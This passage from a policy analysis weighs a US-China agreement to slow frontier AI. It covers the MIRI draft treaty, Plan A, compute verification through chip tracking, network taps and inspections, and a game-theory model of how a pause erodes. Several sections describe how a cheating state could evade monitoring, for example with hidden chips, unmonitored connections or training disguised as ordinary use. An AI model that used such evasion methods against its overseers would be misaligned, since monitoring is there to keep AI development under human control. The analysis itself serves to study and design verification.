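Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. Two independent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as large in hacking skills.

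| Estimate | What it compares | Lead | Leader's time horizon relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Public models on general tests | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 times |
| Amodei | The United States and China overall | 6 to 12 months at most | 3.2 to 10 times |

The last column assumes that time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, and that each lead holds on the kind of task METR tests.

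The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Developers watch general tests most closely, and a company can raise its scores on them by distilling a rival's model or training for the test. Hacking skill may be harder to copy. The seven weeks between the estimates could also matter, since one new Chinese model can close much of a gap.

Unreleased models also make the gap between American and Chinese AI harder to measure. Suppose the best American companies are using models three months ahead of anything they sell, and the best Chinese company has one a month ahead of its public version. If the American lead in public models is three months, the real lead is five. Amodei can see his own company's unreleased models, which outside testers mostly can't, but his company also benefits when officials worry about Chinese competition.

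In Chinese state media, Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in overall performance. That doesn't contradict a lead of several months, because a gap in test scores is hard to convert into time without knowing how fast scores are rising.

If China continued at full speed, an American slowdown could delay the arrival of a given capability by no more than the length of the American lead. At half their usual speed, American companies would use up a three-month lead in six months and a 12-month lead in two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up two to five months of the lead, which fits within Amodei's estimate of the lead but could be all of Raschka's.

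### What open-weight release does to a lead

A lead protects people only while nobody else has the capability. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can train away most of the safeguards. If an American company discovers that its new model is very good at hacking and withholds it, then going by Epoch AI's figure, anyone will probably be able to download something similar in roughly six or seven months. Withholding the model only delays wider access to the capability, though the delay gives developers useful time to fix software.

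China's open-weight models have also given many foreign businesses a stake in its progress. The Global Times cites a spring 2026 report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible US restrictions on Chinese models. If the US government tried to cut off these models, it would face resistance at home as well as from China.

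An agreement would have to cover publishing models as well as training them. Otherwise a company could stay within a limit on training and still give its best model to developers in countries that hadn't signed. Chinese leaders might resist such a rule because they use open models to win influence abroad. But they also care a great deal about political control, and a model that could help anyone attack Chinese networks would threaten them too. China's minister of state security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

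### Racing to superintelligence or putting AI to use

Chinese policy focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The weak orders for H200s, if Bessent is right about them, also suggest that adoption is the priority. A government that thought it was racing to build superintelligence would probably buy every good chip it could, even while developing its own, and would be unlikely to let companies publish their best models for rivals to copy.

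Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has announced plans to work towards superintelligence, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said he is aiming for human-level general intelligence. The speakers in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. In July the commerce ministry boasted, in a statement Xinhua carried in Chinese, that some Chinese models had taken the lead.

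This evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants AI used throughout the economy and lets companies pursue frontier AI, but has not based its national strategy on reaching superintelligence first. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

A government that focuses on adopting AI and doesn't expect superintelligence soon would lose little by promising not to let AI models build their successors unsupervised. But it would see little reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent something it thinks unlikely. American officials who describe AI as a winner-takes-all race, as Trump did when he said that "whoever wins AI wins", may persuade Chinese leaders to take superintelligence seriously as a prize rather than a danger.

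### What other countries could add or spoil

Several other countries control parts of the chip supply chain that neither the United States nor China can replace quickly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory they need. A country would lose more by breaking an agreement if these suppliers then refused to serve it. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions in a similar way. But Chinese officials currently see Dutch and Taiwanese restrictions as part of the American campaign against China, so the threat of a cutoff would be credible only if it applied equally to American violations.

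Other states could also provide experts whom neither side controls. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Its reports won't bind anyone, but a joint finding about recursive self-improvement would be harder for Chinese officials to dismiss than an essay by the head of an American company. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical experience to test models, though Chinese officials might distrust a close American ally.

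The countries most likely to undermine an agreement are those with money and electricity that want to become AI powers themselves. Gulf states are building very large data centres, and a company that faced limits at home could rent computing power there. The November rules on overseas data centres show that American officials already worry about this. Few other countries have the chips and researchers to overtake the leaders on their own, but they could build on open-weight models, which are about three months behind the best public ones. Washington and Beijing could probably begin a short slowdown without other countries, but one lasting several years would have to include those that host the largest data centres.

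## Whether an agreement could be verified and last

Even if every country with large data centres joined a slowdown, each would want proof that the others were keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes workable ways to check some agreements on AI, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It describes poorer prospects for checking rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A limit on training in data centres would therefore be easier to check than a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

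### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the full text of a possible moratorium in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. People could keep using existing models, but companies could no longer train more powerful ones.

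The main limits apply to the total number of computing operations in a training run:

| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for stricter rules in the EU's AI Act. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict before training a model what it will be able to do.

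Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors could leave smaller clusters unmonitored.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, because better methods can improve models without more chips. It exempts safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

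Members of the treaty would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. They could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. They suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages.

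### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a more permissive proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and tells it as a story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main steps are:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to a slowdown. They declare their compute and temporarily stop all new training, while companies keep running existing models.
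2. In the early 2030s, companies resume training in data centres that both countries can audit. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together.
3. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers use these models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
4. In 2040 development restarts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, explained in Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies would share everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

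AI 2040 Plan A rejects a permanent halt mainly on the grounds that any treaty will probably collapse eventually. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's example of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. The plan recommends using the time before then to develop AI carefully, rather than having a race resume in a crisis. It calls a long halt Plan S, and describes it as the better choice if the treaty is stable and stronger models would add more danger than they would help with safety research.

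Both plans depend on conditions that would be hard to meet. The draft treaty would work only if governments kept a ban in force for decades, through many changes of leader. Plan A would work only if people kept control of enormous numbers of expert-level models for at least five years. Lifland, who wants an American pause first, would accept either plan. Kokotajlo also now favours starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with him.

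### How inspectors could check compliance

#### Counting chips

Sales records at the few companies that make advanced AI chips show where many of the chips went. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of compute among the things countries can verify now or in the near future. But there is not yet a shared register of chips, or a right for each side to audit the other's factories.

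New chips would be easier to control than those already sold. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A party that broke the agreement could try to hide the other 1.5%. If the world had computing power equal to 20 million H100 chips, the hidden share would equal 300,000 of them, enough for a serious secret project if one country had collected them all.

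#### Locating data centres

The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces, so satellites and power records can reveal them. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large sites that countries could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the interview with Kokotajlo. Governments would still need to agree on what they must declare and how to settle suspicions about undeclared sites. A cheat could put chips in a military base or spread them among ordinary buildings. Spreading them out would slow training but might not stop it.

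#### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre must still work out whether it is serving customers or training a banned model. They can infer little about this from total computing power. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even knowing the split between training and other work isn't enough, and that inspectors need a record of individual computing jobs.

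*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how they could get one:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the computers.
2. The data centre commits itself to these records by publishing a digital fingerprint of each, so it can't alter them later without being noticed.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. A separate, isolated computer repeats the chosen jobs with approved software and compares the results.

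Repeating only a random sample of jobs makes this practical. If inspectors repeat one job in every 1,000, a cheat who disguises 1,000 illegal jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who disguises 5,000 has a 99% chance. The isolated computer would also have to protect company secrets and customers' private messages.

Parts of this technology already exist. Some chips can prove that nobody has tampered with the code they are running (*AViD Workshop 2026*). In the summer of 2026, the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of chips, and Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*).

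Going from a single rack to a national inspection system would take much more work. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that tests part of the method, Amodo counted only 4 of the 17 necessary engineering tasks as active. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers don't yet know whether they can manufacture suitable taps quickly enough, or whether the taps can handle all the traffic inside a data centre. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one to two years, which seems optimistic given how much work hasn't begun.

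Someone trying to cheat would look for a network connection that isn't monitored, or disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Rerunning more of the recorded computing jobs to check them wouldn't help if the prohibited ones were never recorded.

#### Inspecting sites

On-site inspectors could look for such connections and check that nobody had tampered with the taps. Embedding evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would give inspectors some practice, but no international body has the right to enter AI data centres. Governments would have to create one, train its staff and agree on what they may see. The draft treaty lets inspectors examine training code and data but not remove data or storage devices.

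Surprise inspections are a weak point in the draft. Its governing council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve them, and it acts only when all its members agree. By that wording, either country could block a surprise inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of its biological weapons. The draft does let each country keep gathering its own intelligence, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

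#### Protecting whistleblowers

People can reveal violations that monitoring technology misses, particularly illegal research that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Rodriguez and Cox's summary still lists whistleblower protection among the policies for campaigners to pursue. An international agreement would also need to give whistleblowers a safe way to contact inspectors and promise asylum to those in danger and their families.

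A large secret project is much more likely to be exposed than a small one. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure within a year, compared with 22% for a project with 50 people. But each person's chance of reporting depends on the country. The much larger Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, so the chance that any one person would report it must have been tiny.

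AI may make violations harder to detect, because a project that leaves most of its research to AI models needs fewer people. Governments would therefore want several verification methods that fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. The real figure would likely be higher, because a cheat who hides a whole site from satellites has probably hidden it from network taps too.

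### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that even if everyone keeps the agreement, countries go on adding chips during a pause to serve customers and do safety research. The gap between their best models stays the same, but each year a secret project could use more compute to close it.

Gan's model puts a leading country and a follower in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is *C* if both pause, *R* if both race, and *T* if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* findings a month, so the chance that they miss it for *w* months is e⁻ᵐʷ. If they find it in time, the other country restarts development and both race. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating if

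*C* ≥ (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ)*R* + e⁻ᵐʷ*T*

Rearranging this gives the inspection rate needed for deterrence:

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Inspections cost each country *η* times *m*. Neither will join if that is more than it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't be higher than (*C* − *R*)/*η*. The agreement therefore passes Gan's test only if

*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

The response window *w* is the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. As *w* shrinks, the countries need inspection findings more often, until inspections cost more than the agreement is worth.

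In Gan's main example, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2, *R* is 1 and *η* is 27. Then *ξ* is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, and the countries will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing *ξ* by that rate gives a minimum response window of 6.9 months.

The follower starts six months behind, but needs 12 months to catch up because it learns less by copying as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. If the leader can restart at once, the agreement changes like this:

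| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after inspection costs | Better than racing (payoff 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even if nobody cheats. At the minimum inspection rate, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to deter cheating in the model, but governments afraid of extinction would want much better odds.

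#### What this implies for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in the example, which lasts 18.9 months. Planning a longer pause doesn't make that agreement last longer. It would last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, or 25.5 months if the follower made a verified commitment to do as much safety research as the leader. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would last 10.9 months.

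Extended over a five-year pause, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about two months after four years and just over one month near the end. For inspections to remain worthwhile that long, they would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the example, with everything else unchanged.

Plan A might make the problem worse in one respect. It raises both countries' capabilities together, which would leave them nearly equal by 2035. Gan finds that agreements between equals usually fail sooner. In the model, an agreement between equals lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead would be decisive.

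Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. Compute that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in five years, which chip factories and power grids may not be able to support. In Gan's example, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the longer race after the leader restarted. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it allows an attack.

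The argument is more convincing as a guide to writing a treaty. Governments could limit new chips during the pause, or require faster detection each year. Plan A does neither by default. It calls for more data centres to support safety research, so it would have to show that the safety gained was worth the shorter warning time.

### More efficient algorithms

Limiting chips wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when governments sign the draft treaty would need only 10²² about four years and two months later, few enough that anyone could train it without approval.

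Governments could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. A single discovery can also use up years of safety margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, a reduction that would ordinarily take nearly two years.

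Hidden chips also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then in less than four years the 1.5% of chips that governments couldn't trace could train anything that all the world's chips could have trained at the start. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate must depend heavily on the agreement slowing research. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

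The draft treaty would ban dangerous research, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish it. Publication gives companies less reason to look for breakthroughs, since rivals would see them too, and makes dangerous ideas easier to notice. But a secret project could use every published method. A ban would deny it that help but would require policing what scientists study. It would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can test a new idea on a small computer.

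### Deciding when the agreement ends

Governments also need to know when they could resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a relaxation condition, which lets countries raise the limits, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Finke examined the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mostly set out how a country may leave.

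The draft AI treaty is meant to end when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for this, including a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how many years of success are needed, how much consensus is enough or who decides.

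Countries are less willing to join a pause if it isn't clear how it would end. Suppose a government thinks a five-year pause would be worth the lost growth but a thirty-year one would not. If it can't tell how long the pause will last, it may refuse to sign. It may also fear that a rival will block the restart to keep the government's own country from pulling ahead. Finke adds that opinions about AI change faster than opinions on most policy issues, so governments will want a plausible way out. A government that feels trapped may decide to cheat.

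Each possible condition has a weakness:

- Everyone can see when a fixed date has passed, but the date doesn't show that AI has become safe. Companies can also spend the last year preparing to race.
- A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments may not accept its judgement.
- A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because it would tell governments only about the restricted models. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an accident on purpose.
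- A single global AI project would remove much of the pressure to race, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries can't agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

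This is clearer than an open-ended promise, but it postpones the hardest question. A country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. The countries could discourage this by agreeing at the start that the existing limits will continue until a majority of a scientific panel approves new ones, but some governments would then refuse to sign. Five years is also a long time by Gan's figures, so the countries would need to review the inspections every few months.

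### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A government could abuse an authority's powers to inspect data centres, monitor researchers and forbid training. An official might use chip records to find dissidents' computers, or call a critic's work dangerous research. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, while most other countries would follow rules they couldn't change.

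Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism. They argue that the present course is riskier, because perhaps one to ten people would control an obedient superintelligence built by a company. They propose to limit inspectors' powers, publish how inspectors use them and divide control between countries. Plan A goes further by leaving each country to regulate its own companies while the others watch, so it needs no global regulator.

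Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit. That is a strong reason to begin by limiting chips and large data centres, which few people own, and to restrict research only if those limits are not enough.

Enforcement could also start a war. Countries that fear extinction might bomb a suspected site, and their suspicions might be wrong. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 unusual buildings, 10 of which contain illegal AI projects. If they identify 9 of the 10 but also suspect 5% of the others, about 50 of the 59 buildings they suspect will contain no illegal project. A treaty would therefore need to require an inspection before any attack and give a wrongly accused country a quick way to clear itself.

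Plan A tries to avoid attacks on a rival's territory by placing new data centres abroad. China would build its centres in Canada, and the United States would build its centres in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own computers before its rival's forces could seize them. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It might prevent either side from racing with the new chips, but it relies on Canada and Mongolia accepting a dangerous role. China and the United States would also have to leave extremely valuable machines within their rival's reach, and a false alarm could lead either country to destroy its own.

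Gan's model uses a milder response, in which the other country simply resumes its own development. That carries less risk of immediate war, but it restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat to resume must also be credible. In one version of the model, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat for the first six months than resume development. The threat becomes credible only after safety research has made racing less deadly, so the countries most afraid of a race could have the most trouble deterring one.
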